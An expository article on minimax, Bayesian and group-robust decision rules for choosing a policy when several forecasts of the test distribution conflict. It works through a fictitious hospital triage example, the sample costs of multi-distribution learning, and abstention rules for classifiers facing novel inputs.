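# Minimax and robust decisions when several predictors disagree and only one is accurate

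## What is the decision problem, and what does the guarantee say?

Statistics, economics and machine learning share the problem of choosing an action when predictions conflict. The decision-maker must commit to an action before seeing the conditions in which it will operate, and has reason to think that one of several conflicting forecasts of those conditions is accurate but cannot tell which. A climate planner with six rival climate models may be in this position, and so may a hospital about to install software built on another hospital's records. The best-known answer is the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst result across all the forecasts is the least bad. Critics find the rule far too pessimistic, and several alternatives give up some of its protection in return for better results on average.

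### One classifier, two forecasts

Suppose a new hospital wants to use a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, for triage, which means sorting emergency patients by urgency. The classifier learned from the records of an old hospital, where it does well. Two teams have forecast the new hospital's mix of patients. Both teams divide the patients into familiar ones, with illnesses that are common in the old records, and unfamiliar ones, with illnesses that the old hospital rarely saw and that look harmless on arrival. Unfamiliar patients make up 5 per cent of the total under forecast A and 45 per cent under forecast B.

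Staff at the door cannot tell the two kinds of patient apart, so for now the hospital has to treat everyone alike. It can use the classifier, have a clinician check every output, or switch the classifier off and let nurses do the sorting. Suppose that using the classifier alone causes no loss for a familiar patient and 20 points of harm to an unfamiliar one, who ends up in the waiting room. The average loss per patient is then 5 per cent of 20, or 1 point, if forecast A is accurate, and 45 per cent of 20, or 9 points, if forecast B is. With a clinician's check, the loss is 3.75 points for a familiar patient, all of it time, and 8.75 for an unfamiliar one, because the clinician misses some errors. When nurses do the sorting, the loss is 5.5 points for either kind of patient. These numbers, all fictitious, give the following table.

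| Policy | Expected loss if A is accurate | Expected loss if B is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Use the classifier | 1 | 9 |
| Have a clinician check every output | 4 | 6 |
| Switch the classifier off | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A predictor is a source that gives a probability distribution for what the system will meet in use, as the two teams do here. It can also give a distribution for an answer, such as the chance that a particular patient needs surgery. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in each case, possibly by drawing lots. A hospital that tossed a coin for every patient, heads for the classifier and tails for the nurses, would face a loss of 3.25 under A and 7.25 under B, halfway between the top and bottom rows. The expected loss of a policy is its average loss if a given predictor is accurate. Write P(x) for the probability that predictor P gives to case x, and ℓ(π, x) for the loss of policy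 π in that case. Then

L(π, P) = Σₓ P(x) ℓ(π, x).

Nobody knows which patient will come in next or which forecast is accurate. The economists Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2012), in *Classical Subjective Expected Utility*, call ignorance of the next observation "state uncertainty" and ignorance of the right probabilities "model uncertainty". The average within each column of the table accounts for state uncertainty, but model uncertainty remains because we don't know which column to use.

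### Why the old results do not carry over

The training distribution is the distribution of cases a system learned from, here the old hospital's patients. The test distribution is the distribution of cases the system will be used on, here the new hospital's patients. The word "test" does not refer to any test the system has already passed.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the old hospital's patients were unfamiliar. The classifier's average loss there was only 0.2 points. An average weights each kind of case by how often it occurs, so a loss of 20 points on one patient in a hundred adds just 0.2 points. For a kind of patient who never came in, the loss could be any size even if the classifier's record were perfect. More data from the old hospital would give a more precise estimate of the average loss there, but would not determine the average loss at the new hospital.

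Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, describe the same predicament in medicine. Clinicians who install a prognostic tool do not know how closely their patients resemble those it was built on, and usually have only weak hints, such as an expected change in the ratio of men to women or in the spread of ages. According to the paper, a shift does no harm if the fitted rule is already the best available at every point, because no change in the mix of cases can then make another rule preferable. Wen and colleagues add that this condition almost never holds on real data. Their example is a straight line fitted to a cubic curve. No line follows the curve over its whole range, but one follows it well over a short stretch in the middle, so a line fitted to the whole range can be the wrong one if the new cases all fall in that stretch.

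A predictor can also score well because of an accident in the training data. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, retells what it calls a parable, in which a neural network seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to distinguish sunny photographs from cloudy ones. It adds a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about his own laboratory, where a classifier sorted insects on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles in the slide, which varied with the day of preparation. In both stories, two rules fit the training data equally well, so no score on those data could separate them.

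The hospital example is easier than this in one respect, because someone has measured the classifier's loss on unfamiliar patients, so only the mix of patients is uncertain.

### The accuracy guarantee

The accuracy guarantee is the assumption that at least one of the n predictors is accurate, though we don't know which. If the predictors give the distributions P₁, …, Pₙ and Q is the test distribution, this means that Pᵢ = Q for at least one i.

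This assumption is strong about the set of predictors but very weak about its members. It assigns no probabilities to them, not even equal ones, and puts no limit on how wrong the inaccurate ones are. It also gives no weight to majorities, so B may be right even if nine teams agree with A and only one agrees with B. The same predictor is accurate in every case, whichever policy the hospital picks. "Accurate" refers to the distribution, so a predictor that correctly expects 5 per cent of patients to be unfamiliar may be unable to identify them in advance.

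It is enough for one predictor to give the right expected loss for every policy on offer, even if it doesn't match the true distribution exactly. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, give the example of a statistician who assumes a bell curve when the data follow an exponential distribution. With a large sample, the mistake may hardly matter for estimating the mean, but it may matter a great deal for estimating the probability of landing in a certain interval. Similarly, a forecast that got every patient's age wrong but the share of unfamiliar patients right would still produce the correct column of the table.

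As the set of distributions grows, the guarantee becomes safer but less informative for the hospital. If the set included every conceivable distribution, the guarantee would be certain to hold but would rule nothing out. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) explain that including too few possibilities makes some actions look inferior when they are not, while including too many keeps actions that a realistic set would eliminate. For example, if the hospital had heard only from the team behind forecast A, the classifier would beat both alternatives and there would seem to be nothing to decide. Dominitz and Manski concede that the advice to list the realistic possibilities is too vague to apply, since nobody has defined "realistic".

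They also give a case from criminal justice in which the guarantee would take this form. To judge a law on carrying handguns, researchers need to know what the crime rate would have been without it. They can assume that the rate would have stayed where it was before the law, equalled the rate in places without the law, or changed by as much as the rate did in those places. Each assumption produces a single number. Someone who supposes that one of the three is correct, but doesn't know which, has to choose a policy by considering all three. Dominitz and Manski note that all three assumptions may be false.

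### Blends, and predictors that are each right in some cases

Two other assumptions are easily confused with the accuracy guarantee. One is that the truth is a blend of the forecasts. If half the real patients are as A forecasts and half are as B forecasts, 25 per cent of them are unfamiliar, neither predictor is accurate, and the guarantee is false. For a single decision, the worst-case calculation comes out the same whether or not the hospital allows for blends. Expected loss is an average, so under a blend each policy's loss is the same blend of its two entries in the table, which can never exceed the larger entry. Under the even blend, the losses are 5 for the classifier, 5 for the clinician's checks and 5.5 for the nurses. A long enough record of patients will reveal the difference, because it will point to A if A is accurate but fit neither forecast under an even blend.

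Blending models for prediction does not require assuming that nature is itself a blend of them. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, look for the weights on several models that make the combined forecast score best on data points left out of the fitting.

The other assumption is that each predictor is right in some cases, and here the worst case does change. For example, two new forecasts, C and D, might cover equal numbers of daytime and night-time patients. C predicts that 40 per cent of the daytime patients and none of the night-time patients are unfamiliar, and D predicts the reverse. Under either forecast, a fifth of all patients are unfamiliar and the classifier's expected loss is 4. But if C is right about the days and D is right about the nights, 40 per cent of all patients are unfamiliar and the expected loss is 8,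 twice what either forecast implied. A policy that is safe under C and safe under D may therefore not be safe here. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) describes a form of stacking for data of this kind, in which the weight on each model varies with the input.

### Lists that contain the truth and lists that do not

In 1994, Bernardo and Smith introduced three terms for describing whether a list of models, M, includes the right one, and Yao and colleagues restate them. A problem is M-closed if the process that generates the data is on the list but nobody knows which entry it is. It is M-open if the true process is not on the list and nobody can write it down because they lack the time, expertise or computing power. The intermediate case is M-complete, where the statistician has a fuller model in mind but uses the list because it is easier to compute with or to explain.

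The accuracy guarantee is a strict form of the M-closed assumption, because each predictor here gives one fixed distribution, whereas a statistical model usually has parameters to estimate from data.

Yao sees little reason to believe in the M-closed view, which presumes that the correct model is among the decision-maker's hypotheses, outside rare situations such as computer simulations. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, call this presumption "often questionable" and build a theory without it. Dominitz and Manski find no justification for thinking that one of the six climate models in Manski's earlier work with Sanstad and DeCanio is correct. In 2005, the economists Cogley and Sargent modelled the American central bank as averaging over three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards. Dominitz and Manski point out that two of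 the three did not exist in 1959. Cogley and Sargent gave each of those two a starting probability of 0.01, though no central banker could have listed them in 1959. A hospital that relies on the guarantee assumes that no such theory, or team, is missing from its own list.

### Where the question comes from

Jessica Taylor, the first author of the research agenda with the tank parable, posed this problem in a post called "Conservative classifiers". The post describes a classifier that hands a case to a person when the case is too unlike the training data. Its derivation relies on a single accurate prediction of the cases the classifier will encounter. Taylor lists removing this requirement as a possible extension, for example by choosing a minimax policy when there are many predictors and only one is guaranteed to be accurate, but she did not work out the suggestion. Her wording leaves open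 whether anyone knows which predictor has the guarantee, but the problem exists only if nobody does, because otherwise one would simply use that predictor.

The older source is the statistical decision theory that Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019) describes Wald's decision-maker as listing the states of the world that could be true and judging every procedure by its mean loss in each. Wald took this list as given, calling it "a datum of the decision problem" in a passage that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2012) quote.

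### What the hospital can do

Nearly everyone accepts that nobody should choose a policy that another one dominates. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every predictor and better under at least one. A fourth option with losses of 6 under A and 7 under B would be ruled out because a clinician's checks have lower losses under both predictors. But this principle rules out none of the three policies in the table. The classifier is best if A is accurate, the nurses are best if B is, and the checks beat the nurses under A and the classifier under B. Manski writes that there is no clearly best way to choose among the undominated options.

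In practice, people often settle on one model, estimate it, and act as though the estimate were correct, which Manski calls as-if optimisation. A hospital that did this with forecast A would use the classifier, and would lose 9 points per patient if B were the accurate forecast.

The alternatives use both forecasts. The hospital can choose the policy whose largest loss under either predictor is smallest, which is the minimax rule. It can give each predictor a probability of being right and minimise the weighted average of the losses, which is Bayesian averaging. It can try to limit its regret, the gap between its policy's loss and the smallest loss any policy would have had under the same predictor. If the decision recurs, it can watch what happens to the patients and learn which forecast was accurate. Or it can pay someone to find out which forecast is right, perhaps only in the cases where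 the forecasts lead to different actions.

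## What does the minimax rule do with several predictors?

Under the minimax rule, the hospital finds the largest expected loss in each row of its table and chooses the row where that number is smallest. With n predictors, this means choosing the policy π that attains

min over π of maxᵢ L(π, Pᵢ),

where L(π, Pᵢ) is the expected loss of π if predictor Pᵢ is accurate.

The largest expected losses per patient are 9 points for using the classifier, 6 for having a clinician check every output and 5.5 for letting nurses do the sorting. The minimax policy is therefore to switch the classifier off and use the nurses. The hospital's expected loss will then be 5.5 points per patient as long as one of the forecasts is accurate, and the hospital doesn't need to know which.

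Forecast A does not affect the result. Every option has a loss of at least 5.5 points under B, and a lottery's loss is a weighted average of the options' losses, so no lottery can bring the loss under B below 5.5. The nurses' loss is exactly 5.5 under B and no higher under A. Even if the classifier's loss under A fell from 1 point to zero, the minimax policy would stay the same. Adding a third forecast could raise the guaranteed loss but never lower it, because the maximum would then be taken over one more forecast.

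### When drawing lots helps

In other tables, a lottery beats every fixed action. Consider these three.

| Action | Expected loss if A is accurate | Expected loss if B is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | 6 |

Of the fixed actions, the third has the lowest worst-case loss, at 6. Choosing between the first and second by a fair coin toss lowers the expected loss to 5 under both A and B, because the two actions do badly under different forecasts. At the hospital, every option has a loss of at least 5.5 under B, so mixing cannot bring the worst-case expected loss below 5.5.

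The coin protects only if the conditions don't depend on how it lands. An opponent who saw the result and then arranged the conditions could inflict a loss of 10 every time, and the third action would be safer. The accuracy guarantee rules out such an opponent, because the same predictor is accurate however the coin lands. Kota Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that the timing of the randomization is crucial. If the coin is flipped before the state of the world is determined, it can hedge only "ex ante", as judged before it lands. Once it has picked the first action, the person is as exposed to a loss of 10 as if they had simply chosen that action. If the coin is flipped after the state is determined, each state carries an even chance of losing 0 or 10, and Saito counts this as hedging "ex post" too.

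A lottery also works only if the decision-maker commits to its result. If they reapply the rule after the coin has picked the first action, they face a worst case of 10, while another toss would guarantee 5. They would have the same reason to toss again after every toss.

How often the decision recurs also matters. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) points out that lotteries suit a decision-maker who will act several times and cares about the total, since any single draw may turn out badly. Suppose a hospital faced the second table and tossed a coin for each of 1,000 patients. Counting only the randomness of the coin, its average loss would almost certainly lie between 4.5 and 5.5 under either forecast. If it tossed once and used the result for every patient, its expected loss would still be 5, but its actual average would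 be either 0 or 10.

For a one-off decision, the choice between an expected loss of 5 and a certain loss of 6 depends on how bad each loss is. If a loss of 10 is more than twice as bad as a loss of 6, the third action is better, and the decision-maker should rescale the points before applying the rule. For example, if harm grew with the square of the points, the average harm would be 50 for the lottery and 36 for the third action.

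Lotteries are most useful when there is no action halfway between two others. A doctor can often give a dose midway between two doses, and if the loss curve is convex (it bends upwards), the middle dose is never worse than a coin toss between the other two. A hospital deciding whether to install a classifier has no such middle option. Kuhn, Wiesemann and Erick Delage proved that for any measure of risk that penalises unknown probabilities, there is some decision problem in which a lottery beats every fixed decision. They have in mind problems where the possible actions are restricted, for instance to whole numbers.

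### A game against Nature

Wald interpreted the rule as a two-person game. Watson and Holmes trace the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The decision-maker picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent called Nature picks the worst conditions for that policy. In Watson and Holmes's simplified version, Nature picks the outcome itself. With several predictors, Nature picks only which predictor is accurate, and the patients then arrive by chance. This makes Nature a much weaker opponent. If it could pick each patient, the worst loss would be 20 points instead of 9 for the classifier, and 8.75 instead of 6 for the checks.

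Nature may draw lots as well, giving predictor i the weight wᵢ. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that when both sides may draw lots from finite menus, it doesn't matter who commits first:

min over π of max over w of Σᵢ wᵢ L(π, Pᵢ) = max over w of min over π of Σᵢ wᵢ L(π, Pᵢ).

On the left, the decision-maker chooses a policy first, and Nature then chooses the weights. On the right, Nature chooses the weights first, and the decision-maker then chooses the policy with the lowest average loss under those weights, which is Bayesian averaging.

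It is easy to show that the right-hand side of the theorem never exceeds the left. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at any weights the minimax policy's average loss is no higher than its worst loss, and the best reply's average loss is no higher than that. The reverse inequality can fail unless lotteries are allowed. In the table with three actions, the worst weights Nature can announce are even ones, and the best reply to them has an average loss of 5. A decision-maker with a coin can guarantee an expected loss of 5, so the two sides are equal. Without a coin, the best guarantee is 6, which leaves a gap of one point.

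The weights that attain the maximum on the right are the least favourable weights. At the hospital, let w be the weight on forecast A. The average loss is 9 − 8w for the classifier, 6 − 2w for the checks and 5.5 for the nurses. The nurses have the lowest average loss when w is at most 1/4, tied with the checks at w = 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2 the checks have the lowest, for example 5.4 at w = 0.3, and above 1/2 the classifier does. The lowest average loss is therefore never more than 5.5, and it equals 5.5 for every w from 0 to 1/4, so all of these weights are least favourable.

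Such weights give a short proof that a policy is minimax. Any policy's worst loss is at least as large as its average loss, so if the lowest average loss any policy can achieve at some weights is 5.5, no policy can guarantee a loss below 5.5. Esteves, Izbicki and Stern (2019) present a standard form of this argument in *Teaching decision theory proof strategies using a crowdsourcing problem*. If a policy is Bayesian for some weights and has the same expected loss under every hypothesis, it is minimax and those weights are least favourable.

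One example is a panel of astronomers who vote on whether a blurred image shows a galaxy merging with another. The two possible answers serve as the predictors, because each implies a distribution for the votes. The astronomers err independently, and each is equally reliable whichever answer is true. With equal weights on the two answers, the Bayesian policy is a vote that counts more accurate astronomers more heavily and breaks ties with a coin flip. This policy is minimax because its chance of error is the same under both answers. For three astronomers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, it is a simple majority vote, which is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time under either answer. Any other way of using the votes is wrong at least that often under one of the two answers.

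### Why a minimax policy is also a Bayesian policy

The theorem implies that a minimax policy minimises the average loss at the least favourable weights. Its average loss there cannot exceed its worst loss, which equals the lowest average loss that any policy can achieve at those weights. At the hospital, a Bayesian who gave forecast A a probability of 10 per cent would also switch the classifier off, so an observer could not tell from that choice alone which rule she had used.

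A graph shows why. Each policy is a point, with its loss under A on the horizontal axis and its loss under B on the vertical axis. Lotteries fill in the straight lines between points and the space they enclose, so the attainable points form a region with no dents. A policy that guaranteed a loss of less than 5.5 would lie below and to the left of the nurses' point at (5.5, 5.5), and no such policy exists. A straight line can therefore separate the attainable region from the empty one, and its slope gives the weights on A and B. At the hospital, several lines through the nurses' point work. They range from a horizontal line, which puts no weight on A, to the line that also passes through the checks' point at (4, 6), which puts a weight of 1/4 on A.

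In *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) use the same geometry to prove a broader result, Wald's complete class theorem. It says that, under four conditions, every undominated policy is either Bayesian for some weights or has the same losses as one that is. The conditions are that lotteries are available, the set of hypotheses is compact (roughly, bounded and containing its limits), the expected loss varies continuously from one hypothesis to the next, and the attainable region includes its lower boundary. A hospital with finitely many predictors and options meets all four if it may use lotteries. Outside these conditions, some undominated policies are only limits of Bayesian ones.

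Lotteries are essential here. The third action in the second table is minimax among the fixed actions, but it is not Bayesian for any weights, because either the first or the second action has an average loss of at most 5 whatever the weights are.

The converse is false, because a policy can be Bayesian at the least favourable weights without being minimax. When w is exactly 1/4, the checks tie with the nurses at 5.5, so a Bayesian might choose the checks, whose worst loss is 6. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) has a subtler example, in which a doctor must distinguish Covid from flu using two tests. The first is positive for 90 per cent of Covid patients and 50 per cent of flu patients, and the second has these rates reversed. She knows how reliable each test is but not how their errors are related. Under the least favourable relation, the tests are never both negative,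 so Bayesian reasoning that assumes this relation doesn't determine what she should do if they are. Yet her choice in that case affects her guarantee, and she has to choose at random to keep that guarantee.

Watson and Holmes object that the rule treats Nature as reacting to the decision-maker's choice, and that it does so whatever the evidence about which conditions are plausible. The first objection loses its force once lotteries are available, because Nature then gains nothing by moving second. The second still holds, because the least favourable weights depend only on the losses, not on the forecasters' track records.

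### Blends of the predictors

In economics, the best-known form of the rule is the maxmin expected utility of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, from 1989. As Watson and Holmes describe it, the decision-maker starts from a closed convex set of probability distributions, which means that every blend of two members is also a member, and scores each action by its expected loss under the least favourable one. The hospital's two forecasts do not form such a set, but adding their blends would leave its worst-case losses unchanged, since for any policy and any weights,

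L(π, Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ L(π, Pᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ L(π, Pᵢ).

So the machine-learning literature can describe the same method in two ways. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) takes the worst case over all weighted combinations of several distributions. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) states that the worst combination always gives one distribution all the weight.

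The equality in the formula can fail for other criteria. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes that the usual argument does not cover a loss that is a ratio of two averages. Variance is a simple example of a criterion that can be higher under a blend of forecasts than under any one of them. Suppose a hospital wants a predictable workload, and one forecast predicts no emergencies on any day while the other predicts exactly ten every day. The variance is zero under each forecast, but 25 under an even blend, in which each day has either none or ten with equal probability.

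### Computing the policy

With finitely many actions and predictors, finding the minimax policy is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The unknowns are the probability pₐ of each action a and a bound v on the worst loss. The programme is to make v as small as possible subject to

Σₐ pₐ L(a, Pᵢ) ≤ v for every predictor i, with pₐ ≥ 0 and Σₐ pₐ = 1.

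For the hospital, the two main constraints are p₁ + 4p₂ + 5.5p₃ ≤ v and 9p₁ + 6p₂ + 5.5p₃ ≤ v, and the solution is p₃ = 1 and v = 5.5. Every linear programme has a companion problem called its dual. Here the dual is Nature's side of the game, and solving it gives least favourable weights.

The programme stays manageable when the policy can treat different cases differently. If staff could distinguish 20 types of patient and had three options for each, there would be about 3.5 billion fixed policies. But the expected loss depends linearly on the probability of each option for each type, so the programme can solve for those 60 probabilities instead of listing every policy.

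A model with millions of parameters requires another method: playing the game repeatedly. Nature starts with equal weights on the predictors. In each round, the learner improves its model against the current weighted mixture. Nature then multiplies each predictor's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's loss under that predictor, and rescales the weights to sum to one. This update is called multiplicative weights, or Hedge.

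In the table with losses (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6), suppose a loss of 10 doubles a predictor's weight. At even weights the first two actions tie, and suppose the learner takes the first. It loses 10 under B, so B's weight rises to 2/3. The average losses are now 6.7 for the first action, 3.3 for the second and 6 for the third, so the learner switches to the second. It loses 10 under A, A's weight doubles, and the weights are even again. The learner keeps alternating between the first two actions and never takes the third. A lottery over its past choices approaches a fair coin toss between those two actions, which is the minimax policy.

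Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, explain why this works in general. Each player's shortfall is the gap between its average result and what its best single choice would have achieved against the opponent's actual moves. The sum of the two shortfalls limits how far the averaged policy can be from minimax. With multiplicative weights, Nature's shortfall after T rounds is at most on the order of √(log n / T), so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. Bai and colleagues average the model's parameters over the rounds, which is valid if the loss is convex in those parameters. A deep neural network's loss is not, so this proof does not cover networks trained in the same way.

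### Group distributionally robust optimisation

In machine learning, the minimax rule over a finite list of distributions is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) gives the version for a fixed dataset. The developer splits the data into groups, computes each model's average loss in each group and chooses the model whose largest group average is smallest.

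The groups may be hospitals, regions or topics, and often all of them exist at once. A developer who wants a model to serve every group acceptably well has a different aim from a hospital that will see only one of two forecast populations, but the calculation is the same for both.

*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists uses of group DRO in training language models, including making a model reliable across topics and fitting it to the preferences of different groups of people. A method called DoReMi runs group DRO on a small model to decide how much text of each kind to use in training a large one. One weakness the paper describes is that a few outliers can dominate the worst case. A remedy called DORO discards the fraction of cases with the highest losses. At the hospital that could backfire, since the classifier's highest losses fall on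 the unfamiliar patients who account for the high loss under forecast B.

### What it costs in samples

If a predictor gives its probabilities, the hospital can calculate expected losses directly. But some predictors are simulators or archives of records, from which a learner can only draw cases. Making a robust decision then takes extra work, which grows with the number of cases the learner must draw. The cases help the learner estimate each predictor's probabilities, but not determine which predictor is accurate.

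The number of cases a learner needs depends on the number of distributions n, the tolerance ε and the VC dimension d. The tolerance is how far the result's worst-case loss may exceed the best achievable. The VC dimension measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is, as the largest number of cases that the rules can sort into two classes in every possible way. Learning from one distribution takes on the order of d/ε² cases. A learner that fixes its sampling plan in advance and draws equally from n distributions needs about n times as many.

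Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, showed that the multiplication by n is avoidable. Their learner plays the repeated game and chooses which distribution to sample as it goes. For a finite set of candidate rules, learning from n distributions takes on the order of n log n / ε² more cases than learning from one. The learner needs only one case from the current mixture to improve its model, while Nature needs a case from every distribution to measure the model's loss under each. But Nature's cases do not depend on the current model or weights, so the algorithm can reuse them in later rounds. The paper also gave the first bounds on how well group DRO performs on new cases.

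For infinite sets of rules with VC dimension d, this method needed more cases than the theoretical minimum. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs about (d + n)/ε² cases, which matches the minimum apart from logarithmic factors. The table below applies the formulas to d = 100, n = 10 and ε = 0.05. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the ratios between rows are informative.

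| Setting | Order of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | d/ε² | 40,000 |
| n distributions, sampling plan fixed in advance | dn/ε² | 400,000 |
| n distributions, sampling on demand, lottery over rules allowed | (d + n)/ε² | 44,000 |
| n distributions, sampling on demand, one fixed rule from the set | at least dn/ε² in hard cases | 400,000 |

The last row shows that lotteries matter here too. The data-efficient methods produce a lottery over rules, and Zhang and colleagues proved that requiring one fixed rule from the original set can bring back the factor of n. A developer can replace the lottery with a majority vote of its rules, which always gives the same answer to the same case. When the vote is wrong, at least half the rules by weight are wrong, so its error is at most twice the lottery's. This is why Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao guarantee only that a fixed classifier's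 worst-case error is at most about twice the best achievable.

Sampling on demand also takes time, because each batch must wait for the results of the last. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, studied how many rounds of sampling are necessary. If some rule makes no errors under any distribution, three rounds reduce the factor of n to about √n, and a number of rounds proportional to log n removes it. If no rule is perfect, their method reaches the optimal sample size in about √n rounds. The number of cases per round may also vary, for instance with the hours medical experts have for labelling. Bai and colleagues designed a method for convex losses that adapts to such changes. For any fixed number of cases per round, from one to n, it needs on the order of n log n / ε² cases in total.

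The number of cases needed also depends on the quality of the labels. When a perfect rule exists, about (d + n)/ε cases are enough, far fewer than (d + n)/ε² when ε is small. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) derives a bound that moves smoothly from the first figure to the second as the best achievable error grows. With a single distribution, the number of cases stays low even when the labels are moderately noisy. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) proves that this does not hold with several distributions, even if the same rule is best for all of them and the learner may use a different rule for each. The learner has to check whether its rule is good enough under every distribution, and distinguishing an error rate of 25 per cent from one of 26 per cent takes on the order of 10,000 cases.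 With n distributions, it must either repeat that check n times or learn each distribution separately.

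## When should a classifier abstain if forecasts of its inputs disagree?

So far the hospital has had to make the same choice for every patient. Suppose staff can now see on arrival whether a patient has an injury, a fever or a rash. The hospital can then use the classifier for some patients and abstain for others, which here means having a clinician decide at a known cost. But it now knows only the classifier's average loss over the old records, not the measured loss for each kind of patient that the earlier table used.

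The engineer C. K. Chow introduced the option of abstaining for a fixed penalty in 1957, in work on character recognition. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) recounts that he later derived the best rule by weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for abstaining. We should abstain on each case where the classifier's expected loss exceeds the penalty for abstaining, but we usually don't know that loss.

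Many systems use the classifier's own confidence instead. The usual design gives each case a confidence score and abstains when the score falls below a threshold (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*). This works less well when the mix of cases changes. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports tests on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the shifts grew stronger, abstention stopped separating easy cases from hard ones, and the classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence. The triage classifier could fail in the same way, because its unfamiliar patients look harmless.

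*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes "ambiguity rejection" (abstaining where mistakes are likely) from "novelty rejection" (abstaining on cases unlike the training data). Taylor derives a rule for novelty rejection in a post on conservative classifiers.

### Taylor's rule for one predictor

Let p_train(x) be the probability of case x in the training distribution and p_test(x) its probability according to a predictor that we know to be accurate. Let c(x) be the cost of using the classifier on case x. This cost is unknown and never negative, but its average over the training distribution is at most 1:

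Σₓ p_train(x) c(x) ≤ 1.

Learning theory gives bounds of this kind for a classifier that has done well on enough training data. Setting the bound to 1 only fixes the unit of loss. Abstaining has a loss of k in the same unit, so k = 4 means that the loss from leaving a decision to a clinician is four times the classifier's maximum average loss on old patients.

A policy π gives the probability π(x) of using the classifier on case x. Its expected cost is

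k(1 − Σₓ p_test(x)π(x)) + Σₓ p_test(x)π(x)c(x),

where the first term is the cost of abstaining and the second is the cost of the classifier's decisions.

Taylor chooses π by the minimax rule, with the cost function c as the unknown. For a given policy, we first need the c that does the most damage without breaking the training bound. Think of the bound as a budget of 1 that Nature can spend on different cases. Raising c(x) by one point uses p_train(x) of the budget and adds p_test(x)π(x) to the expected cost. Nature therefore does best by spending the whole budget on the case where p_test(x)π(x)/p_train(x) is highest. If a tenth of the old patients had fevers, for example, c could be 10 for fevers and zero for everyone else. The worst expected cost of π is

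k(1 − Σₓ p_test(x)π(x)) + maxₓ p_test(x)π(x)/p_train(x).

A case that never occurred in training uses none of the budget, so the policy has to abstain. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) call such cases "blind spots" and give the example of lung scans that show signs of Covid-19, which are absent from any training data collected before 2019.

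Now suppose we are willing to let the maximum in the formula be as large as some number d. Then π(x) can be at most d·p_train(x)/p_test(x). Every abstention costs k, so within that limit we should use the classifier as often as possible:

π(x) = min(1, d·p_train(x)/p_test(x)).

The rule lets the classifier predict freely on cases that are about as common as they were in training, but rarely on cases that have become much more common.

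It remains to choose d. With this policy, the worst expected cost is

k Σₓ max(0, p_test(x) − d·p_train(x)) + d,

and Taylor's instruction is to pick the d that makes it smallest. The formula implies a simple way to find it. Raising d by a small amount adds that amount to the last term. It also lowers the first term by k times that amount times the share of the training data on which the policy still sometimes abstains. We should therefore keep raising d until that share has fallen to 1/k or less. With k = 4, we stop once the cases on which the policy sometimes abstains make up no more than a quarter of the training data. If k is less than 1, d stays at zero and the system always abstains.

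An example from Kalai and Kanade shows why d can exceed 1. Training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and test cases evenly between 0 and ½, so every test case is twice as common as in training. With d = 1, the system would abstain half the time, and its worst-case loss would be k/2 + 1. With d = 2, it would never abstain, and its worst-case loss would be 2. Never abstaining is therefore better when k is greater than 2.

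The limit on π(x) comes from Taylor's earlier work on quantilisers. *Quantilization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a quantiliser as a proposed AI design that picks a reasonably effective action from a distribution of human-like actions instead of the most effective action available. A quantiliser takes each action at most 1/q times as often as it occurs in the human distribution, where the designer sets the fraction q. Its expected loss is therefore at most 1/q times that of the human distribution, whatever loss each action causes. In the classifier's rule, d corresponds to 1/q.

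### Replacing the forecast with a batch of new cases

Kalai and Kanade proved a bound of the same form as Taylor's. The expected loss is at most k Σₓ max(0, p_test(x) − d·p_train(x)) plus d times the error bound for cases like the training data, with d ≥ 1 chosen to make the total smallest. Their method uses labelled training cases and a batch of unlabelled test cases, without needing to know p_train or p_test. It considers every classifier in a given family that fits the training labels perfectly, then chooses where to abstain to minimise the worst-case loss on the batch, given that any of those classifiers could be the true rule. The resulting bound is nearly as good as if the learner had known both distributions.

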